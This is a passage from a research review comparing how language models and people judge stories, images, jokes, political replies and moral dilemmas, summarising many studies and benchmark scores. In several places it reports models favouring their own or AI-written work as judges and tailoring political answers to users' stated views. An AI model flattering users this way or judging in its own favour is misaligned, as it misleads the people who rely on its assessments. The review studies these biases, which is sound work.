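Two judge models took both tests and did much better on LitBench. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70% on LitBench and 56% on WritingPreferenceBench's English fiction, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% and 41%. Since the models were the same, the difference must come mostly from the texts, the readers or the instructions. Amateur stories vary a lot in quality, while two stories by good language models may be harder to tell apart. Upvotes also usually come from more readers than a three-person panel has.

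Upvotes are an imperfect record of majority preference, because a reader can upvote both stories or see only one. Some of the prompts Fein and colleagues tried asked the judge which story Reddit users would upvote, rather than which was better. They kept the prompt that worked best for each family of models, so some scores may measure how well a model predicts upvotes instead of its own taste.

Success at judging Reddit stories carried over only weakly to AI writing. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories, then used a trained reward model to pick the best and worst for each of 40 prompts. Readers preferred the story it ranked highest 57% of the time and the one it ranked lowest 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs. They should have been easy for a judge with a good grasp of readers' taste, since the reward model had ranked the two stories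 at opposite extremes.

LitBench also offers little evidence that models need to reason to match readers' taste. Training a model to explain itself before choosing lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. On the writing tasks in *RMGAP* (2026), a model that only gives scores reached 67.7%, while one that writes out its verdict reached 62.4%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found the opposite on pairs of stories, but it compared models' choices with those of another model trained on readers' votes, not with the readers' own choices.

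What a model learns to reason about may matter more than whether it reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a judge choosing between only two texts can pick the right one for a bad reason, and ordinary training then rewards that reason. They trained models on people's written critiques as well as their choices, which improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks they used, including LitBench.

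### Lay readers and trained writers

Scores for literary taste depend heavily on who the readers are. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, to write short passages in the style of 50 celebrated authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on the author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

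The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage as better written, calculated from the study's odds ratios. The kappas measure how much readers within each group agreed on writing quality.

| Readers | Chose AI with instructions only | Chose AI trained on the author | Kappa, instructions only | Kappa, trained on the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
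| General readers | about 57% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 |

With instructions only, the two groups leaned in opposite directions, so a judge that reliably matched one group's choices would usually get the other's wrong. General readers also barely agreed among themselves. Their lean towards AI is clear over thousands of choices, but a different panel could easily change the majority on any single pair.

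*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a higher figure for an overlapping experiment, in which trained readers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. The two results are compatible if the higher one counts the majority vote of three readers. If each reader has a 73% to 74% chance of choosing the human passage, at least two of three will choose it about 82% to 83% of the time.

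The groups also gave different reasons. General readers mostly wrote about flow and clarity, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) found a similar division when it modelled the preferences of 101 readers across five collections of stories. Readers in one cluster, mainly lay readers, put more weight on readability and rich vocabulary, while those in the other, mainly experts, put more on how themes develop and how emotion rises and falls.

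### Whose taste do models share?

Models' taste generally looks closer to that of general readers than to that of trained writers. Without special training, the best models picked the more popular Reddit story over 70% of the time. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a study in which three models' judgements of stories had almost no correlation with experts'. The experts agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.41), but a correlation well above zero was still possible. These studies used different texts and measures, so the comparison is rough.

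Models may also rate AI writing higher than general readers do. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected ratings of 100 human and 100 AI stories without revealing who wrote them. People gave the human and AI stories similar creativity scores, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The LLM judge gave the human stories 4.90 and every AI story a 5.

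The judge also seemed to rate creativity differently from people. Its creativity scores were most closely tied to how elaborate a story was and were unrelated to its surprise scores, while people's creativity ratings were more closely tied to novelty, originality and surprise. On the human stories, the judge's rankings correlated with people's at only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Its scores were crowded near 5, which makes stories hard to rank, so pairwise comparisons might have matched people's rankings better.

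Models' tastes also seem more uniform than people's. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), ratings varied much less among LLM judges than among 96 lay readers. Asking several models is therefore a poor substitute for asking several people.

An early study, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), found that ChatGPT agreed with English teachers that human stories were better than GPT-2's. This is weak evidence that models share experts' taste, because GPT-2's stories were probably so bad that it took no expertise to rate them lower.

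### Writing what people like

A model can write popular stories without being a good judge of writing. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers compared human and AI stories, and 67% of their ratings favoured the AI story as more enjoyable. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 51% to 64% that recent judges scored on WritingPreferenceBench, because it depends on how good the human writers were, while a judge's score depends on how similar the two texts are. A model can also write in one style that many people enjoy, but to judge well it has to tell which of two enjoyable texts they will like more.

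The same study shows that people can enjoy writing they recognise as kitsch, depending on what they take the word to mean. The researchers gave groups of readers different definitions. Among readers who found the AI story kitschier, those told that kitsch is easy, fluent art had an 80% chance of enjoying that story more, compared with 29% for those told that kitsch is simply bad art.

### Predicting choices between images

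Image reward models use the same Bradley-Terry formula as the text models described earlier, but they score an image together with its prompt. Developers train them on people's choices between pairs of images.

According to *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), this method assumes that a preference depends only on the quality of each image, not on how the two interact. Majority preferences don't always fit that assumption. Suppose a third of people rank a photograph above a painting and the painting above a cartoon. Another third prefer the painting, then the cartoon, then the photograph. The rest prefer the cartoon, then the photograph, then the painting. Two thirds then prefer the photograph to the painting, two thirds the painting to the cartoon, and two thirds the cartoon to the photograph. No set of scores can match all three majorities. A model that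 compares both images together could match them, but it can't score an image on its own.

General-purpose models that accept images can also judge them. In *Generation Navigator* (2026), one such model agreed with people on about 70.3% of image comparisons. This figure excludes comparisons that either the people or the model called a tie, so it leaves out many of the hardest ones. Errors in the data can also lower scores. *RubricRM* (2026) reports that GenAI-Bench, a widely used set of about 1,700 image comparisons, contains some mismatched images and wrong labels.

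Whether an image follows its prompt should be easier to judge than whether it is beautiful. If someone asks for three red cups on a blue table, a judge can count the cups and check the colours, but can't check beauty the same way. A small comparison in *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) found a similar difference for text. An LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.89 with one person's ratings of 30 meeting summaries, which have facts to check, and at 0.74 on 30 poems.

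The 70.3% figure for images doesn't measure how large this difference is, because the model's score combined the two qualities, with 70% of the weight on following the prompt and 30% on visual quality. Agreement on beauty alone could be much lower.

*Draw and Tell* (2026) separates fine detail from prompt-following by comparing detail only on prompts that every image generator tested had followed correctly in all four attempts. But Claude Opus 5.5 made all the choices behind the paper's main preference results, so they reflect its taste rather than a human majority's. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also relies on an LLM judge, on the grounds that existing reward models cover only one or a few aspects of what users want.

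If image judges favour AI work as the story judge did, having them compare two AI images won't reveal that bias. *RealGen* (2025) reduces this problem by including real photographs. It had GPT-5 choose the more realistic image in each pair, and used the choices involving photographs to check whether GPT-5's preferences were plausible. The same check wouldn't work for beauty, since many people might prefer a striking AI image to an ordinary photograph.

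## Do models find the same things funny as people do?

Models pick out the jokes that people find funny more often than chance, but usually only slightly. They are considerably better at explaining why a joke is supposed to be funny.

### Ten cards and one player

Cards Against Humanity is a party game in which players complete the sentence on a black card with an often crude phrase from a white card. On the game's test website, a person plays alone and chooses the funniest of ten white cards. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. They left out rounds that took the player less than 10 seconds or more than two minutes, because the player may not have been paying attention. Each model played every round twice, with the white cards in a new order the second time.

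The models picked the same card as the player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random picks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. The researchers also tried a rule that ignores the black card and picks whichever white card had won most often in 84,110 other rounds. It matched the player 19.1% of the time, more than any of the models. The rule had an advantage because it was based on other people's choices in this game, while the models were given no examples. Still, its score shows that some cards appeal to many players regardless of the black card, and the models made less use of this than they could have.

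A score of 18% may not be as low as it sounds, because nobody knows how high a score was possible. Each round records one player's choice, not a majority's, and the data don't show how often a second player would have picked the same card. Suppose the favourite card in every round attracts 20% of players and the other nine share the rest equally. A perfect predictor would then score 20%, and two players would agree only 11% of the time, so a model scoring 18% would match a player's choice more often than another player would. If the favourite instead attracts half of all players, 18% is a poor score. The popularity rule shows only that the highest possible score is at least about 19%.

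Models could also match some groups of players closely even if the average match is low. Fettach and colleagues found no sign of this among the 824 players they could identify, but they had too little data to detect small differences.

### What the models picked instead

Pairs of models picked the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds. Even the least similar pair agreed more often than any model agreed with the players. When given the same ten cards in a new order, models repeated their earlier choices 50% to 63% of the time.

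Some of the inconsistency came from the position of the cards. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the third card, Grok 4 the last and Claude Opus 4.5 the early ones. These preferences for certain positions can't explain why the models agreed with each other, because the researchers compared one model's picks from the first card order with another's picks from the second.

Shared preferences for certain topics are a better explanation. Cards about bodies and bodily fluids made up 31% to 40% of the picks by every model except GPT-5.2, compared with 21% of the players' picks. Those four models also chose sexual cards more often than players did, while GPT-5.2 chose them less often and chose cards about random objects more often. All five models picked cards about politics and society about half as often as players did (6% to 8% against 14%), and cards about identity even less often relative to players (3%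 to 5% against 10%).

Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may steer models away from the offensive humour that the game rewards. That would fit the results for identity cards, but not four models' preference for crude ones. The prompt had also told the models that profanity and political incorrectness were fine. A formula based only on topic and position predicted 36% of Grok 4's picks but 17% of GPT-5.2's, so some models' choices depend on more than these two factors.

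### Jokes in the wrong place

In the Japanese comedy game Oogiri, players get a topic and reply with a punchline. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, took 200 topics from two Oogiri websites, along with the answers that had received the most votes, the fewest votes and an average number. They added jokes written by three models, a deliberately serious answer from GPT-4.1, and a popular answer to an unrelated topic. Four native speakers and the three models rated each answer from 0 to 4. The table shows the average ratings for funniness.

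| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Written by models as a joke | 1.64 | 2.88 | 3.23 | 2.86 |
| Serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Popular answer to another topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

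People rated the misplaced answers the least funny, below even the serious ones. The models rated them far above the serious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated them almost as highly as the most popular human answers. GPT-4.1 gave them 2.62 out of 4 for relevance, while people gave them 0.94. These answers were good jokes on their original topics, so the models may have responded to the comic phrasing or imagined a connection that people didn't see. The models were much better at distinguishing jokes from serious answers than good jokes from bad ones.

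The models also overrated jokes written by models. People rated these jokes between the average and the least popular human-written answers, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 rated them above the most popular ones. The story judge in the previous section also overrated AI writing, giving every AI story top marks for creativity.

The models' funniness ratings for individual answers correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27. Disagreement among the four raters must account for some of this weak correlation, but it can't explain why the models rated the misplaced answers 1.5 to 2.6 points too high on average.

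People's funniness ratings were most closely tied to how relatable an answer was, while the models' ratings were most closely tied to how novel it was. In one topic, the task was to come up with something to say while tearing up a coupon. People gave a funniness rating of 2.00 to a popular human answer, "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'", and 0.75 to GPT-4.1's joke that the coupon now had zero calories.

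### What three raters can show

Ajayi and Mitra tested whether a model could tell which of two model-written jokes people would prefer. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, was the main judge for *HumorGen* (2026), their project to train a small model to write jokes. It agreed with the majority of three people on 35 of 60 pairs (58.3%). The researchers describe this as well above chance, but a coin flip would do at least as well about 12% of the time.

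The three people barely agreed with each other either. They were unanimous on 31.7% of pairs, while three coin flips would all match 25% of the time. On average, any two of them agreed about 54% of the time. At that level of agreement, even a perfect predictor of what most people prefer would match a panel of three on at most about 72% of pairs. The margin of error on the judge's 58.3% runs from about 46% to 70%, so the judge could be anywhere from no better than guessing to nearly as good as a perfect predictor.

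The pair's other study has a similar problem that is harder to see. In *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks models by how funny their jokes are, three people judged 90 pairs of jokes. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.416 among the people and 0.432 when the Llama judge was included, which looks like moderate agreement. But the researchers recorded each vote as the name of the model that won. Suppose nine models appear equally often and everyone votes at random. Two votes on the same pair will name the same model half the time, while votes on different pairs will do so only a ninth of the time:

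α = 1 − (1/2) / (8/9) ≈ 0.44

Random voting would therefore produce about the same alpha as the study found. The result is almost no evidence that the judge is good, though it may still be.

Small panels can reveal large failures, especially when researchers average over many jokes, as in the Oogiri study. But they need many more pairs to detect a modest advantage over chance. A study would need about 280 pairs to have a good chance of distinguishing a true match rate of 58% from 50%.

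HumorRank gives stronger evidence of how LLM judges go wrong. When Llama 3.3 70B scored jokes on four qualities, 88.5% of its total scores were exactly 70 out of 100. Pairwise comparisons avoided this but introduced the risk that judges would favour their own jokes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose their own joke in 87.5% of 40 comparisons. GPT-5's choices may have been fair, since Llama also preferred GPT-5's jokes 84% of the time. Llama preferred Gemini's only 63% of the time, so Gemini probably did favour its own jokes.

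### Explaining a joke and ranking it

*The New Yorker* magazine's caption contest offers a much larger panel. Each week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, readers send in more than 6,000 suggestions, and visitors to a website rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. In the usual test, a model chooses between a caption from the crowd's top ten and one ranked about 1,000th. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the best earlier result, from versions of GPT-4, at about 67% accuracy. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) gives about 70% for GPT-4 Turbo.

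Failing to understand the jokes seems to explain only a small part of these scores. Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's o1-preview explain the captions, and a humour expert judged that more than 85% of its explanations captured what was funny. Giving the explanations to GPT-4o raised its accuracy at choosing the funnier caption only from 73% to 76%. A tired pun and a brilliant one can both be explained correctly, so understanding two captions isn't enough to predict which one people will prefer.

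Newer models show the same gap. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on matching, where a model picks which of five captions belongs to a cartoon, and on three kinds of ranking. Guessing would score 20% on matching and 50% on ranking.

| | Matching | Ranking, finalist set | Top 10 or about 1,000th | 30s or 300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.3% | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
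| o4-mini | 75.1% | 62.6% | 60.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.0% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| Same model, trained on captions | 69.3% | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| 21 non-experts | 53.0% | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| One expert | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% |

OpenAI's o3 beat non-experts at matching by 30 percentage points but was slightly behind them at ranking captions in the finalist set. It was better than they were at telling top-ten captions from those ranked about 1,000th. Ordinary people aren't very good at predicting the crowd's taste, so o3's 69.1% may be strong compared with an individual's score, though weak as a prediction of the majority.

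The expert's 60% and 40% seem to be based on very few captions. In Zhou and colleagues' study, five experts, including cartoonists and editors, averaged 78% on a similar version of the easier task and 62% on the harder one. They judged only 50 pairs of each kind, but their scores suggest that o3 could still have improved.

### Training on the audience's votes

Telling a model whose taste to predict helps less than training it on that audience's choices. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o nine descriptions of people who might vote in the contest. The most helpful, of a female lawyer, raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5%. They also trained it on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons. On 100 new cartoons, the trained model chose the caption the crowd preferred 82.4% of the time, up from 67.3% with prompting alone. On the harder pairs, it improved from 53.9% to 63.2%, about level with the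 average expert.

This training set is small, but it draws on far more than 5,580 human judgements, because the correct answer for each pair comes from a crowd's ratings. The result therefore doesn't show that a few individual ratings would be enough. It also applies to one magazine's audience, and a model trained on these votes might do no better at predicting what Cards Against Humanity players enjoy.

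The model Vural and colleagues trained improved by about 20 points on the finalist set and 9 points on comparisons of top-ten captions with those ranked about 1,000th. On captions ranked in the 30s and 300s, it stayed close to chance. The crowd presumably sees less difference between those captions, so there is less for any model to learn.

HumorGen used an LLM judge's rankings for preference training, so it can't show whether human ratings help. LLM judges rated the resulting model no funnier than one trained only to imitate highly ranked jokes.

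More detailed descriptions of the audience may help a little. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge captions as a series of invented people, each with a long life story. The majority of its 20 choices matched the crowd's favourite in 59.2% of 49 contests, compared with 51.0% when it got only short demographic descriptions. The difference of four contests could easily be due to chance. The average share of its choices that went to the crowd's favourite rose from 52.0% to 59.8%, which is better evidence of a real but modest improvement.

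## Do people on both sides approve of how models frame political issues?

The New Yorker's caption tests treat voters as a single audience. On political issues, people often split into opposing groups, and a reply can win an overall majority even if most of one group rejects it. Suppose 60 liberals and 40 conservatives rate two replies about gun control. If 80% of the liberals and 20% of the conservatives approve of the first, it gets 56 approvals out of 100. If 55% of each group approve of the second, it gets 55. The first reply has slightly higher overall approval, even though four in five conservatives reject it. With 40 liberals and 60 conservatives, approval of the first reply would drop to 44%, while approval of the second would stay at 55%.

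### Opinions, slant and approval

Readers' approval of a model's text is different from the slant they see in it, and both are different from the model's answers to an opinion survey. A model that refuses to discuss abortion shows no obvious slant, but few people would approve of the refusal. A model that picks the liberal option in every survey could still write a summary that conservatives consider fair. Readers may also like a reply because they notice that it leans their way.

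Early research relied mostly on surveys. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues introduced OpinionQA, which compares models' answers with US opinion polls. The main results, according to *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), were that models' answers differed systematically from the public's and changed when the researchers told a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Those models are long out of date, and multiple-choice answers don't show much about how a chatbot explains an issue. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that neither the midpoint of a political test nor the public's average opinion is inherently neutral.

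Survey scores may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) varied the stated identity of the person asking and argues that such tests partly measure models' tendency to give the answer that person expects.

### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by how people on each side of an issue rate a reply. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval scores, a reply is on the Pareto frontier when no other reply could raise one side's score without lowering the other's. The neutral reply is the one on that frontier with the smallest gap:

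maximum equal approval = the frontier reply with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

A refusal that both sides score at 0.30 has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier if one side scores another reply at 0.68 and the other side scores it at 0.69. A reply that one side scores very high and the other very low may be on the frontier, but its gap is too large.

The researchers chose equal approval because they think neutrality is meant to keep both sides' trust, as a mediator must. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose fair rules without knowing their own position in society. They deliberately avoided a majority standard, so if 90% of people support a policy, the other 10% as a group count just as much.

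### How the PARETO study worked

To test this definition, Stray and colleagues built a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 values-based issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit posts and lightly edited them. The questions ranged from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. One was, "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

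Each question got eight replies of about 150 words, 1,600 in total. Five of the eight were the default replies of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one reply arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one that gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended with the trade-offs.

The 7,434 US participants each stated their position on four issues and read one reply about each issue, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each reply, such as "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The researchers grouped people by their position on each issue, not by party. Most participants took both liberal and conservative positions, so the "conservative side" of one issue includes people who were on the liberal side of another.

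The approval scores are average ratings, not shares of people. "Strongly disagree" counts as 0, "disagree" as 0.25, "neither" as 0.5, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. A score of 0.68 could mean that 72% of people agreed and the rest were neutral, or that only 36% strongly agreed and the other 64% were neutral. In the second case, most people didn't approve, so the scores don't show whether a majority of either side approved.

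### What both sides approved of

The table gives average approval over all 20 issues. The last column shows how often each kind of reply, out of the eight tested, came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
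| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

GPT's default replies had the largest gap of the five models. When the researchers asked it for balance, its score rose by 0.08 on the conservative side and fell by only 0.03 on the liberal side. So GPT could write replies that both sides rated about equally. The other models might be able to do this too, but only GPT wrote balanced replies for the study.

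Grok's average gap was close to zero, partly because it leaned in opposite directions on different issues. Its replies were more popular with the liberal side on abortion and universal basic income, and with the conservative side on deportation and transgender athletes. On average, both sides also liked its replies less than Claude's.

Overall, each side scored the balanced reply only 0.06 lower than the reply that argued its own case. On every issue, at least one kind of reply scored above 0.60 with both sides, and on school vouchers and hate speech the best kind reached 0.70.

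Results for single issues are less certain. Each kind of reply got about 186 approval ratings per issue, or roughly 93 per side if people split evenly. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error on the gap between the sides would be about 0.09, so on some issues the reply that came out best may have done so by chance.

### Where balance cost more

On abortion, the conservative side's approval fell by 26% when GPT gave a balanced reply instead of arguing that side's case. On moving police funding to social services, the liberal side's approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues think these readers disliked seeing the other side's case at all, since both sides always got equal space. But GPT may have argued one side's case less well in the same space.

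Replies to politically or emotionally charged questions also got lower approval than replies to neutral ones, especially when the replies were models' defaults. A model may annoy one side by accepting a charged question's assumptions and the other by challenging them. Readers' dislike of the questions themselves could also explain some of the drop.

### Perceived slant

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans which way models' answers to political questions leaned. The study used 30 questions and 24 models from eight companies. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

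In one answer about the death penalty, an Alibaba model argued for abolition and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to use the model.

The slant study and PARETO both found that GPT's default replies leaned left and that an instruction to be balanced helped. Their results for Grok differ. In the slant study, readers in 2025 rated models from xAI, Grok's developer, as the second most left-leaning, while PARETO found almost no average gap in approval between the two sides. The studies tested different versions of Grok, so its replies may have changed. They also measured different things, perceived slant and approval, and a liberal can recognise that a reply leans left but still dislike it for being blunt or badly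 argued.

### The companies' own tests

AI companies usually test neutrality by having another model grade replies, which lets them check thousands cheaply. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), a version of GPT-5 graded replies to about 500 questions on 100 topics. The grader checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier OpenAI models. As in PARETO, replies to charged questions showed more bias, and strongly worded liberal questions increased it the most.

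Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison isn't perfectly fair because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their makers' system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any.

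Stray and colleagues object that such tests don't measure public opinion, cover only a single liberal–conservative axis, and use private methods. Anthropic published its test's data and grading instructions, so the last objection doesn't apply there, but the lack of public opinion is still a weakness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness grades, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the two models apply a standard consistently, but it doesn't show that liberals and conservatives would accept that standard.

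The automated grades may reflect what people notice, since GPT and Llama had the two lowest scores in Anthropic's test and the two largest approval gaps in PARETO. This could be a coincidence, because the comparison covers only five model families and the two tests used different versions of most of them.

### How the question changes the answer

People on opposite sides also ask about issues in different words. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested how this affects the answers of ten models on ten contested topics in the US, UK and Australia. Some pairs of questions differed only in terminology, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In these pairs, the models' positions moved an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale toward the side whose term was used.

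Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with publicly available weights and in 4.2% for three closed models. The closed models varied widely. GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

Building a political assumption into the question had a larger average effect, 1.14 points, but this effect is harder to interpret. A model could agree that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy without contradicting itself, yet the multiple-choice scoring would count those answers as leaning in opposite directions.

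Models also adjusted their answers to users' stated politics. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Users' race, gender, age and education had little effect. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) found a similar pattern in a small test where ChatGPT had to infer the user's politics from earlier remarks.

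High approval from both sides may not mean that a model is balanced. In PARETO, people rated one-sided replies highest when they agreed with them. A model could therefore please both liberals and conservatives by giving them opposite accounts, even though neither group would approve of what the other was reading. PARETO avoids this problem by showing both sides the same replies, but nothing ensures this when people use chatbots on their own.

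A test's instructions can affect its results as much as its questions do. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, a Washington Post investigation found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* notes that the Post limited answers to 30 words, and repeats the test under looser conditions. The table shows how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments.

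| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions on length or style | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| As above, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the US should conquer territory for its resources. Few Republicans would defend the answer the Post labelled right-leaning. But a reply can present both sides and still favor one. When two other models graded the replies more strictly, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's showed some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's.

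### The Swedish election of 2026

Most of this evidence is American. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) had six models write essays, speeches, posts and other texts in Swedish about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September election. When the request didn't specify a side, ChatGPT wrote mostly neutral text on 77 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided support for 50 and DeepSeek for 38, and no model mostly opposed any proposal.

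The proposals came from both left and right, so a model that supports them doesn't necessarily lean either way. On a scale from −2 to +2, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. These models may have gone along with whatever the request proposed. One supposedly neutral request asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites support. Grok was more consistent, scoring −0.46 on the third gender and +1.92 on the repeal.

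All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The distances may also be a poor measure of sympathy. The researchers coded each party as 1 or 2 points from neutral on every issue, so perfectly balanced text would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The models' distances, which ranged from 1.45 to 1.92, all fall within that range.

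A Danish study was less reassuring. Stephanie Brandl says in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) that the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. Her team used a quiz that matches voters with candidates. The quiz requires one position on each question, whereas an essay can present several.

Neither study measured approval. Bruinsma and colleagues compared texts with parties' positions rather than with voters' reactions. They used a model to sort the texts by stance and had not yet finished checking its labels against those of human coders.

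### Does every issue deserve two sides?

The case for balanced replies is strongest when people disagree about values and both sides need a source they can trust. In PARETO, people who liked a balanced reply often praised its impartiality, even where it differed from their own views. Only 4% of ratings of balanced replies were strongly negative, compared with 14% for one-sided replies.

Some participants rejected the idea that their issue had two sides. One wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Among people who strongly disliked a balanced reply, 10% complained of false balance, or about one in 250 of everyone who read a balanced reply. Others may have had the same objection but given higher scores. Some readers wanted the model to take a stand, and one praised a Grok reply on gun control for not sugar-coating its answer. Others found it dehumanising when a reply weighed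 costs and benefits on what they saw as a moral question.

Stray and colleagues reply that a view held by many people is already part of the debate, and that excluding its supporters may turn them against democracy. They would still leave out some positions, such as incitement to violence, and suggest choosing among the rest by number of supporters. If an answer has room for five positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a fifth of the population would be represented. This rule is easy to defend for disputes about values, but it would also include a false factual claim that a fifth of people believe.

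The researchers expect readers to object to misleading arguments, which would make the best-rated replies more accurate. They haven't tested this, because they chose issues that facts alone can't settle. Hall told Harrison that some facts and principles may matter more than whether people see a slant. He and his coauthors plan to study issues where the facts are clear, and he suspects that people may see even a plain statement of those facts as biased.

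## How closely do models match people on moral dilemmas?

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Nearly everyone gives it to a patient who is younger, healthier and drinks less than the other, but people disagree when one patient has waited longer and the other would gain more years of life.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models from 2024 and 2025 chose which patient should receive a kidney. When one patient was the better candidate on every attribute, usually more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. In several scenarios where the attributes conflicted, most models chose the patient that most people had not. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to how much the patient would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. The models'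 preferences were stable, so random error doesn't explain the mismatch.

### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

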